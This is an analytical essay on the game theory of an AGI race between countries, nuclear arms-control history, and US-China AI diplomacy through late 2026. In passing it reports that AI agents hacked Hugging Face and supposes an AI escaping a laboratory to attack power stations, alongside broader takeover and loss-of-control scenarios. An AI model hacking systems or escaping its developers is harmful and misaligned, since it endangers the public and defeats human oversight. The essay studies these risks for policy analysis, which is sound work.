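Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its speed equals its skill minus its care, and the fastest team wins. The winner's level of care is the chance that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, every team suffers a disaster.

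The result depends partly on *enmity*, which measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. It runs from 0, where a team does not mind who builds a safe AI, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as the disaster itself. Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and one is ahead by 0.3. With enmity at 1, the weaker team loses nothing by dropping all its precautions. The stronger team must then limit its care level to about 0.3 to win, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With enmity at 0.5, the weaker team would rather lose to a fairly careful rival than win recklessly. The stronger team can therefore raise its care level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

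In this model the size of the disaster does affect behaviour. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing 0 and disaster −200. Losing is a third of the way down from victory to disaster, so enmity is one third, and the leading team in the example can raise its care to 0.9. If disaster is worth −900, enmity falls to 0.1 and the leader can be fully careful. As disaster gets worse, losing seems milder by comparison, so the weaker team becomes less willing to gamble.

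In the model, adding more teams can increase the danger. Better information can too, because a team that knows it is slightly behind may see that cutting corners could put it ahead. Abraham and colleagues add that the model doesn't explain why the teams are investing in AI in the first place. Each team can choose to be more careful but cannot leave the race, so the model can't show whether fear would persuade anyone to stop.

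### When two countries can hold back

Abraham and colleagues at RAND build their own model around that choice. Two countries each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI carefully or sacrifice safety for speed. The first to develop it receives *A* and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one speeds up, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. If either speeds up, both lose *c*, which represents the expected harm from accidents, misuse or war.

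Suppose the rival is being careful. Being careful too is worth 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* on average. Speeding up is worth (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Being careful is the better choice when

*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The right-hand side is what a country can expect to gain by getting ahead. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, to use invented numbers, speeding up brings an expected gain of 24. If the shared loss is 20, the countries face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by speeding up whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the shared loss is 30, a country that trusts its rival to be careful has no reason to speed up.

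The size of the danger therefore affects a country's choice only while its rival is careful. Once the rival speeds up, both countries will suffer *c* whatever the first country does. Speeding up is still worth an extra 24 to that country, and would be worth the same if *c* were 30 million. Great enough fear can keep both countries careful if they already are, but it can't get them to slow down if each expects the other to race. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China would need a shared view of the risks and a way to check on each other.

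They also consider a longer game in which AGI could arrive in any round and both countries benefit from ordinary AI progress until it does. Suppose the shared loss is 10, so that speeding up brings a net gain of 14 if AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent a round, restraint is stable when careful development yields about 1.6 more per round than speeding up. If the chance is 50 per cent, careful development has to yield 14 more per round. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is when the danger is likely to seem most real.

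The model assumes that careful development carries none of the shared cost. It also leaves out the possibility of a country doing well by coming second and copying the winner, which would make waiting more attractive. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds existential risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

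### How the catastrophe drops out of the calculation

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts from a race that is already under way. David Tan, a finance researcher, revised the paper in May 2026. In his model two countries are about to finish an AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it or let the other go first. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and *D* the loss that each country suffers if it is not. If the loser of the race gets nothing, the two payoffs are:

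Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both. When a country subtracts one payoff from the other to see which is better, this term disappears. Leading is better than following whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, or in other words when

*V* > *I* / π.

Tan calls this limit the *preemption threshold*, and it does not contain *D*. He then asks when deploying would be worth it for a country that had no rival to worry about. The leader's payoff has to be above zero, which requires

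*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

This is the *survival threshold*, and it rises with *D*. Tan calls the range between the two limits the "suicide region", where a country expects to lose by deploying but to lose even more by letting its rival deploy.

In an invented example, the prize is 100, the cost of deploying is 10, the chance of safety is 0.6 and the loss from a catastrophe is 200. Leading is worth 60 − 80 − 10, or −30, and following is worth −80. The preemption threshold is about 17 and the survival threshold is 150. A prize of 100 lies between the two, in the suicide region, so each country races at a loss. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, leading would be worth −750 and following −800, so leading would still be better by 50.

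Tan correctly concludes that a greater danger widens the suicide region, but the sign in his Proposition 3 is reversed as printed. He subtracts the survival threshold from the preemption threshold and says that the result rises with *D*, when it falls. The width of the region is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold. It grows with *D* because a larger *D* raises the survival threshold and leaves the preemption threshold unchanged.

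He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. Here π is the chance that a first strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, and *D* is the harm from retaliation if it does not. A country that waits is assumed to survive unharmed, so waiting is worth zero. Attacking is better than waiting only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

With the same numbers as before, the limit is 150, so a country would not attack for a prize of 100. If retaliation were ten times as bad, the limit would rise to 1,350. A secure second strike makes π very small, which raises the limit further. Advocates of racing often draw the same contrast. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes their reasoning and quotes one of them, Hunter Ash. Ash says that AI has no mutually assured destruction because the loser cannot suddenly build its own system in retaliation.

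The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether countries race to build AGI, but its probability does. In the example, leading beats following by 100π − 10, where π is the chance that the AGI is safe. If π fell from 0.6 to below 0.1, neither country would want to lead, because an AGI that would almost certainly fail is worth too little. This weakens Tan's argument about "warning shots", limited disasters that might frighten governments into caution. He argues that a warning shot would fail because it would only raise their estimate of *D*, the size of the catastrophe. But an accident could also convince governments that their own systems were unsafe, which would count against racing even in his model. It would have to lower their estimate of π a long way, since a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 would still leave leading ahead by 20.

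Tan thinks governments should change the prize instead. If the winner had to give the loser a share *S* of the value, leading would be better by (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*. In the example, a share of 42 per cent would remove the reason to lead. But the winner would by assumption dominate the loser, so it is hard to see who would make it pay. He also suggests that developers put up a large deposit and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to correct the incentive fully. He admits nobody could afford that, but thinks a smaller sum would still help.

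### What happens if the other side might wait too

The limit for a nuclear attack and the survival threshold in the AI race have the same formula. The results differ because Tan assumes that in the nuclear case a country that waits is safe, while in the AI case its rival deploys anyway.

An addition to the earlier example, not in Tan's paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose that if one country waits, its rival deploys with probability *q*, and otherwise nobody deploys. Leading is still worth −30, but waiting is now worth −80*q*, because the danger arises only if the rival deploys. Racing is the better choice only if *q* is above 0.375. A government that put the chance of its rival deploying at one in three would do better to wait.

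The size of the catastrophe now matters again. Racing pays when

π*V* − *I* > (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*.

With the prize, cost and chance of safety unchanged, this gives the following limits.

| Chance that the rival deploys if one waits | Loss from catastrophe above which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 1,250 |
| 0.99 | 12,500 |
| 1 | No loss is large enough |

The bottom row shows Tan's result. Even at 90 per cent, restraint would return if the catastrophe were more than 12.5 times as bad as the prize is good, and most people would surely consider human extinction worse than that. But a government might not count extinction as an almost unlimited loss, and it might think its rival certain to deploy. Tan defends his assumption by saying that Abraham and colleagues describe the time before a race, whereas in his model the rival's acceleration is the default.

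Waiting could also allow more time for safety research. Tan assumes that the chance of safety rises with the time spent on research, but he compares leading and following at the same moment. Suppose that three years of research gave the 60 per cent chance in the example, and that the rival was certain to deploy, but only after two more years of safety work. By his formula, the chance of safety would then be about 78 per cent. Waiting would be better than leading for any catastrophe with a loss greater than about 273, even with *q* at 1. This holds only if the rival uses the two years to make its system safer.

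The actual value of *q* depends on how governments and companies behave, so it can't be derived from a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against an opponent that was certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and point out that a country can affect what its opponent does. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, though they warn that China may feel forced to try if Americans keep describing AI development as a race. On this evidence, a value close to 1 for China alone looks too high.

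However, China is not the only possible rival. If ten other developers each had a 20 per cent chance of deploying while one government waited, there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them would deploy. An agreement between the United States and China would lower *q* by much less if it left out other countries or failed to bind American and Chinese companies. Monitoring can also either slow a race or speed it up. Tan thinks that a country in the lead would feel free to slow down if it could see that its rival was years away, while a country that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

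Nuclear deterrence can break down for the same reason, when leaders fear losing their missiles to a surprise attack and no longer think waiting is safe. Tan is therefore contrasting a calm nuclear standoff with an AI race in its last days. The contrast would be weaker if the nuclear powers were in a crisis with vulnerable missiles, or if the countries racing to build AGI were still years away from it.

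### The saviour premium

The calculations so far use the same chance of building a safe system for both countries. In practice, each may think it would be more careful than the other, which would give it an extra reason to race. Tan calls this extra reason the *saviour premium*, and it equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety.

Suppose a government in the earlier example gives its own system a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 per cent. Leading is still worth −30, but following is now worth −100. The advantage of leading grows from 50 to 70, and the extra 20 is the saviour premium. If the catastrophe were worth −2,000 instead of −200, the premium would be 200. A greater danger therefore gives this government a stronger reason to race, and the people most worried about extinction may be the most eager to do so.

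Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a correction to the faults of its competitors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case for the United States in 2024, writing that a healthy lead would let it give up some of that lead for safety when the time came. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be under control. They also doubt that China would do nothing while the United States got so far ahead.

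Two rivals can each believe that they are the more careful one, though at least one must be mistaken. Each would then count a saviour premium and race harder. Governments do not often think their enemies much safer than themselves, but if one did, the premium would turn negative and fear would be a reason to let the rival go first. In the example, if the rival's chance of safety were 90 per cent, following would be worth −20, slightly better than leading at −30.

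Together, the saviour premium and the probability *q* determine how the size of the catastrophe affects a government's decision. If deploying its own system would raise the total chance of disaster, a greater catastrophe gives the government more reason to hold back. If deploying would leave that chance unchanged, as Tan assumes in his basic model, the size of the catastrophe has no effect. If the government believes that deploying would lower the chance, a greater catastrophe gives it more reason to hurry. With the chances of safety at 60 and 50 per cent, this happens once *q* goes above 0.8.

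### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. People who want such a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. In their reply, *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions but argue that they are also the best reasons to avoid a race.

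The advantage would be decisive only if the technology improved in a sudden leap, because with gradual progress rivals could keep up or step in early. But a sudden leap would leave researchers little time to learn to control the new system, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on a much stronger one. A larger prize would therefore tend to come with a lower chance of safety. Tan's model treats prize and safety as independent, so it may overstate how attractive the largest prizes are. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a system able to overpower foreign armies would be able to overpower the state that lost control of it.

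Winning might also be worth less to a country than its leaders suppose. Even if a superintelligence were perfectly controlled, whoever controlled it, perhaps a company or a small group of officials, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a successful coup much easier. A race meant to save American democracy could therefore end it, especially since the project would have to be fast and secret. Katzke and Futerman add that rivals who understood the stakes might attack the project before it was finished.

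They conclude that a race for superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives this result only if the second country's payoff comes first in each pair.) With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, but that threshold is low because of the payoffs they chose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show the choice as supporters of racing see it, with racing alone worth 4 and mutual restraint only 3. A country with those payoffs would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

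Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational government would race despite the danger. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. The US government considers these two outcomes equally bad because it values its own survival above everything else. It therefore races, since it prefers a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome to a 20 per cent chance, and it would make the same choice if that outcome were ten times worse.

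The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Second World War, when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He later said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. For someone who agrees that extinction is worse than conquest, the choice in the American example depends on how much worse it is and how likely China is to go ahead. Suppose China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and ignore any benefits of winning. The United States would then do better to hold back if extinction were more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese domination. If it saw a 90 per cent chance that China would go ahead, extinction would have to be more than 81 times as bad.

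## How governments have responded to dangers facing all humanity, from the bomb to superintelligence

Governments have rarely reasoned as Compton did. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states so often fail to act against dangers that threaten everyone, and concluded that great powers usually fear each other more than they fear those dangers. The history of the atomic bomb mostly supports him. Some scientists and writers still hope that superintelligence will be different, because no government would want to lose control of it. American and Chinese leaders had discussed AI risks several times by November 2026, so there is a short record to compare with that hope.

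### Fear for humanity and fear of the rival

Sears drew on the international relations scholars Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, who use *securitisation* to mean persuading an audience that a group's survival is at stake, so that the audience accepts measures it would normally refuse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, many Americans accepted wide new powers of surveillance. *Macrosecuritisation* is the same process for a group larger than a nation, which for Sears meant all humanity. Russell and Einstein attempted it in 1955. An attempt fails if governments hear the warning but carry on much as before.

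*Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reprints the summary of his dissertation. Because no world government exists to act for humanity, he argued, the great powers together determine whether anyone does. Each power hears both that the bomb threatens humanity and everyone should give it up, and that an enemy's bomb threatens the nation, which should build its own first. Sears thought three conditions decided which view won: the stability of the balance of power, which domestic groups influenced the public and officials, and the leaders' own beliefs. When these conditions favour the national view, he wrote, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the existential threat.

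Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, warned that treating dangers to all humanity as matters of national security could make them worse. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, similarly thinks that the strategic habits of rival great powers have given deterrence its intellectual support and obscured the case for protecting humanity as a whole. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are wary of this alternative and ask whether Sears's policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. A government asked to give up a weapon for the common good might well have the same doubt.

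Sears's theory can explain any failure afterward but can't predict one if the only evidence that leaders feared a rival more than extinction is that they kept competing. Testing it requires separate evidence of what leaders believed at the time, such as letters and records of meetings. Sears also studied only three cases: the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014.

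### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the US government set up a committee on the international control of atomic energy. Its expert board included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The board doubted that inspectors could stop a country from diverting uranium from its power stations into weapons, because they would have to prove what the country intended. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. An inspector who found anyone else refining uranium would know at once that something was wrong. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have plants of their own and some time to react.

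This became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of it to the United Nations. Baruch added that any country that broke the rules must be punished, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States, which then had about nine bombs, would give them up only in stages and after the control system was working. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" ("quick" here means living).

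The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later. He wanted a treaty that banned atomic weapons immediately and required all existing ones to be destroyed within three months. He proposed to set up control afterwards and keep the veto. Moscow had reason to insist on the veto, since the United States could usually count on a majority in the UN in 1946.

Each country's proposal required the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop work on a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. The Americans, under Gromyko's plan, would destroy their bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

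An invented example shows how much trust Baruch's plan required. Suppose that a world without atomic bombs is worth 10 to the Soviet Union, giving up its own bomb while the Americans keep theirs is worth −50, and a world in which both have bombs is worth 0. Accepting the plan then makes sense only if Moscow sees at least an 83 per cent chance that the Americans will keep their side of the bargain. If Soviet leaders come to fear nuclear war, so that a world with two arsenals is worth −20, the chance they need falls to 50 per cent. If they fear nuclear war as much as an American monopoly, at −50, they need hardly any trust. So fear of a common danger can replace trust, but it has to be nearly as strong as fear of the rival.

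The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on nuclear weapons while the UN discussed how to control them. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his spies in the American programme were supplying it with designs. In July 1946 Truman told Bernard Baruch, who had presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy to the UN, that America should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm. The same month the US Navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and on 1 August Truman signed a law that stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan had no chance in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.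 The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

All three of Sears's conditions were unfavourable to international control. The war had just overturned the balance of power, the scientists who wanted international control had less influence than officials who distrusted Moscow, and neither Truman nor Stalin was convinced of the need for it. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Matthew Rendall's summary of his own research, Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for such measures, and Stalin seems never to have considered them. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence about what two frightened leaders would do, because neither man was very frightened of the bomb itself, only of what the other might do with it.

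### Why the chance did not come back

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Rendall builds on Sears's work to explain why governments didn't try again once they had become frightened. He uses the *Collingridge dilemma*, named after a British scholar of technology. A new technology is easy to control, but people disagree about whether they need to control it. By the time they agree, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to give up.

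In 1946 no country yet relied on the bomb for its security the way some later would. A decade later, hydrogen bombs had made the danger to humanity obvious, but by then NATO was relying on nuclear weapons to make up for its smaller armies. A government that wanted to abolish them would have had to pay for many more soldiers or accept a greater risk of invasion.

Rendall also thinks deterrence persists partly because people neglect very rare disasters, even apocalyptic ones. He calls this the "tragedy of the uncommons" and expects the same pattern if governments start spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The spraying would hide the warming only while it continued, and governments might feel free to go on burning coal. If a war or pandemic then interrupted the spraying, temperatures could soar.

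Many people think superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because its danger would pass once researchers learned to give such a system the right aims. Rendall isn't sure. Getting AI systems to share human aims may be less like curing polio than like curing all disease, and a solved problem may not stay solved. In that case, the risk would build up over the years, as it does with nuclear weapons.

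He quotes an image from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one below, but at the top rung the ladder explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

Arithmetic shows why they might keep climbing. Suppose a climber cares only about money and treats the explosion as losing all of it. The next rung is worth trying unless it has more than an 80 per cent chance of being the top one, because a one-in-five chance of five times the money is worth as much as what the climber already has. If the chance is only 10 per cent at each rung, every step looks like an excellent bet, yet the chance of an explosion within ten steps is 65 per cent. A climber who valued staying alive, or who considered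 all ten steps at once, would stop much earlier.

Governments have sometimes acted together against a common danger. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut production of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and both the United States and the Soviet Union joined. But manufacturers could develop substitutes, and a country that kept making the old chemicals gained no power over others.

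The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer comparison because it dealt with weapons. President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because a country with hydrogen bombs had little use for them and didn't want poorer countries to acquire a cheap substitute. The United States and the Soviet Union then agreed to the 1972 treaty, which banned biological weapons worldwide but provided for no inspections. In the following years the Soviet Union violated it by secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history.

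Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. They look for the reason in how people think about time, since anyone who accepts the warning has to accept that humanity's time may be running out. This is compatible with Rendall's point that people can easily believe in rare disasters and still put off dealing with them.

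### The case for hoping that AI is different

Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, is fairly hopeful that governments will cooperate to prevent AI from taking over, though he is gloomy about many other things. In Shanghai in July 2025, he said that governments would not cooperate against cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, because they want to use these against each other. But he said they share an interest in preventing an AI takeover. No government wants one to happen anywhere, he argued, so a country that found out how to prevent it would be glad to tell the others. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had cooperated to avoid nuclear war at the height of the Cold War.

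Sharing of this kind has a good precedent. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authority. The Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer couldn't fire a missile, and they lost nothing by helping, because the devices did not make Soviet missiles more accurate or more destructive.

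Methods for controlling AI might not be as harmless to share. Hinton thinks that making a system benevolent may require different techniques from making it clever, in which case a government could publish the first and keep the second secret. The history of chatbots gives some reason to doubt that the two can be separated. Researchers concerned with safety helped to develop a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers, which also made the systems far more useful and helped to set off the commercial race. If the methods that control a powerful AI also make it reliable enough for an army to use, a government will hesitate to share them with its enemy.

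The superpowers cooperated to avoid a nuclear war while each went on building weapons for one, so the nuclear precedent supports a narrower conclusion than some people draw from it. The equivalent for AI would be warnings, hotlines and shared safety research while the race continued. Hinton's argument gives good grounds for expecting that much cooperation. For the race to stop as well, each government would have to believe that its own system was dangerous, not just its rival's.

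Yudkowsky and Soares go much further. They call for an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, because they think it would kill everyone if built with anything like present methods. Many people in the 1950s expected a nuclear war, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it didn't happen because leaders on both sides understood that they would die in it themselves. They hope leaders will halt superintelligence if they understand that it would kill them too.

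This argument has the advantage of not requiring rivals to like or trust each other. But avoiding nuclear war usually meant not giving an order when everybody knew what would follow. Halting superintelligence would mean ordering rich and popular companies to stop doing something that had so far made money and killed nobody, and then enforcing the ban for decades. The argument's own image of a ladder explains why this is harder, since nuclear leaders knew roughly where the top rung was and AI developers don't.

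Verification is also difficult, but not hopeless. The largest AI systems need huge data centres and advanced chips, which inspectors could look for. Rendall and colleagues expect that better software will eventually let people build superintelligence with ordinary hardware, so a ban based on chips might delay superintelligence for years but not permanently. Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on the record of nuclear peace, which is too short to prove that fear will keep preventing nuclear war.

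### What the United States and China have done

The United States and China first formally acknowledged the danger on 1 November 2023, when they signed the Bletchley Declaration with 26 other countries and the European Union. The declaration said that the most advanced AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Later that month, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their officials should discuss AI.

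American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting instead of a joint statement, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's account, they affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and to develop military AI prudently. Neither government was known to have had to change its plans to agree to this. Inspectors also could not have verified compliance, because software that recommends a nuclear strike looks much like software that launches one.

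American policy changed in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety. In July his administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. China presented itself as the country that wanted rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which could be based in Shanghai. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported that the United States had rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies.

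Xi's proposal isn't evidence that China feared superintelligence. He spoke of AI as a public good that should benefit people everywhere, and a country that hosts a new world organisation gains influence over its rules. Rendall and colleagues cite a report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people connected with the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to build it. If he is right, this is an example of Sears's second condition, since much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that profit when Washington fears China.

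Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and again in Washington in September. By then OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, so officials had a concrete example of an AI incident. On 26 September the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the AI dialogue is meant to let each side notify the other of threats connected with AI.

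On the same day, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He thought it was at least a year ahead of China, and he didn't want to share its work. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. Truman's government reasoned similarly about nuclear secrets in 1946, and its lead lasted three more years.

Xi and Trump held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued new rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state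 newspaper Global Times.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, gave the American account the next day in a television interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He described the agreement in several ways that differ in meaning. At one point he said that humans should be involved in any military decision an AI makes, which would require a person to take part whenever a drone chose a target. He also said that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, which would allow a general to order an offensive and leave the drones to choose targets for weeks.

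Bessent added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, in which the United States had to stay ahead. That day Trump also announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, a report for the Epoch Times. "But whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters, using his preferred abbreviation for superintelligence. He had said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Trump's position illustrates the Collingridge dilemma. He could accept some rules, but so much money already depended on AI that he ruled out expensive ones.

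CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, an analysis written just after the meeting, noted that the White House had not yet published its own account and that the leaders had agreed to draw up an "action plan" for a relationship of strategic stability. The plan could one day contain real limits on AI, but the leaders had not announced any.

Trump, Xi and Putin, the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers, met in Shenzhen and repeated in a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) traces that sentence to Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address and his 1985 joint statement with Gorbachev. The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no talks on reducing their arsenals (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'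 from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply with the declaration. The full text, which the Greek news site Newsbomb printed in *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), does not mention AI.

### Communication, limits and military restraint

Fear can lead rivals to talk, limit what they build, or hold back in their military competition. The year after the Cuban missile crisis is a useful benchmark because the crisis had clearly frightened both superpowers badly.

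| | After the Cuban crisis | United States and China on AI, to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | A direct link between Washington and Moscow, June 1963 | An incident channel and a dialogue, agreed in September 2026 |
| Limits on development | A ban on nuclear tests except underground, August 1963 | None agreed |
| Military restraint | No direct war, but growing arsenals | Statements on human control of nuclear weapons and of major operations |

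Governments began with communication in both cases because it takes little effort and doesn't require either side to give up an advantage. It could still prevent a war. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese power stations, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and Washington could explain that it was an accident. But the warning would help only if Beijing believed it, and a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message.

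The test ban of 1963 shows that fear can help bring about an agreement when the conditions are right. Radioactive fallout from tests was falling on every country, and scientists could measure it in milk and in children's teeth, which gave people visible evidence of a shared, if limited, harm. The ban was also easy to monitor and accept, because the superpowers could go on testing underground. They did so for decades, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

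Governments have reached no such agreement on AI because its worst harms have not yet happened, checking software is harder than detecting an explosion, and a limit that slowed dangerous development would shrink the leading country's lead. The United States limits AI development in China by restricting its access to chips, but does so to stay ahead, and China opposes the restrictions as a hostile act. So the only effective limit that either government has put on the other comes from rivalry, and it probably makes a limit based on shared fear harder to negotiate.

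There is only slight evidence of military restraint. The commitment on nuclear weapons has survived a change of American president, and if Bessent's account is right, the two leaders have now extended the principle to conventional war. But neither military has given up a weapon it wanted. On 30 September 2026, between the two summits, the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The Pentagon estimates that China's nuclear arsenal will grow to about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

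Fear of losing control may not be the main reason for the talks. Trump and Xi were also trying to prolong a truce in their trade war, and one of the analysts CNA interviewed thought that Trump badly needed a success after his party lost both chambers of Congress in November. Xi had long wanted to be seen as a leader in setting rules for AI. But a trade truce does not require a channel for AI incidents, and it would be odd to set one up without expecting incidents. Most plausibly, both governments are worried enough about an AI accident to want a telephone line, but are unwilling to slow their own AI development because they fear each other's.

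## Fear of a rival's superintelligence as a cause of attack, and the plan to make it a deterrent

A government that fears a rival's AI can race against it or attack it, perhaps by planting malicious software that spoils months of work or firing missiles at a data centre. The attacker may be acting out of fear for humanity, with no wish to dominate anyone. In the late 1940s Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, because he thought an atomic arms race would destroy civilisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky reasoned similarly about AI in *Time* magazine in 2023. He called for an international ban on building more advanced AI and wrote that the countries behind it should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". David Abecassis mentions the article in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the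 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### Why a deal usually exists, and how a shift in power can destroy it

War kills people and costs money, so two governments that could foresee its outcome would both be better off agreeing to that outcome without fighting. James Fearon's article *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the puzzle of why governments still go to war.

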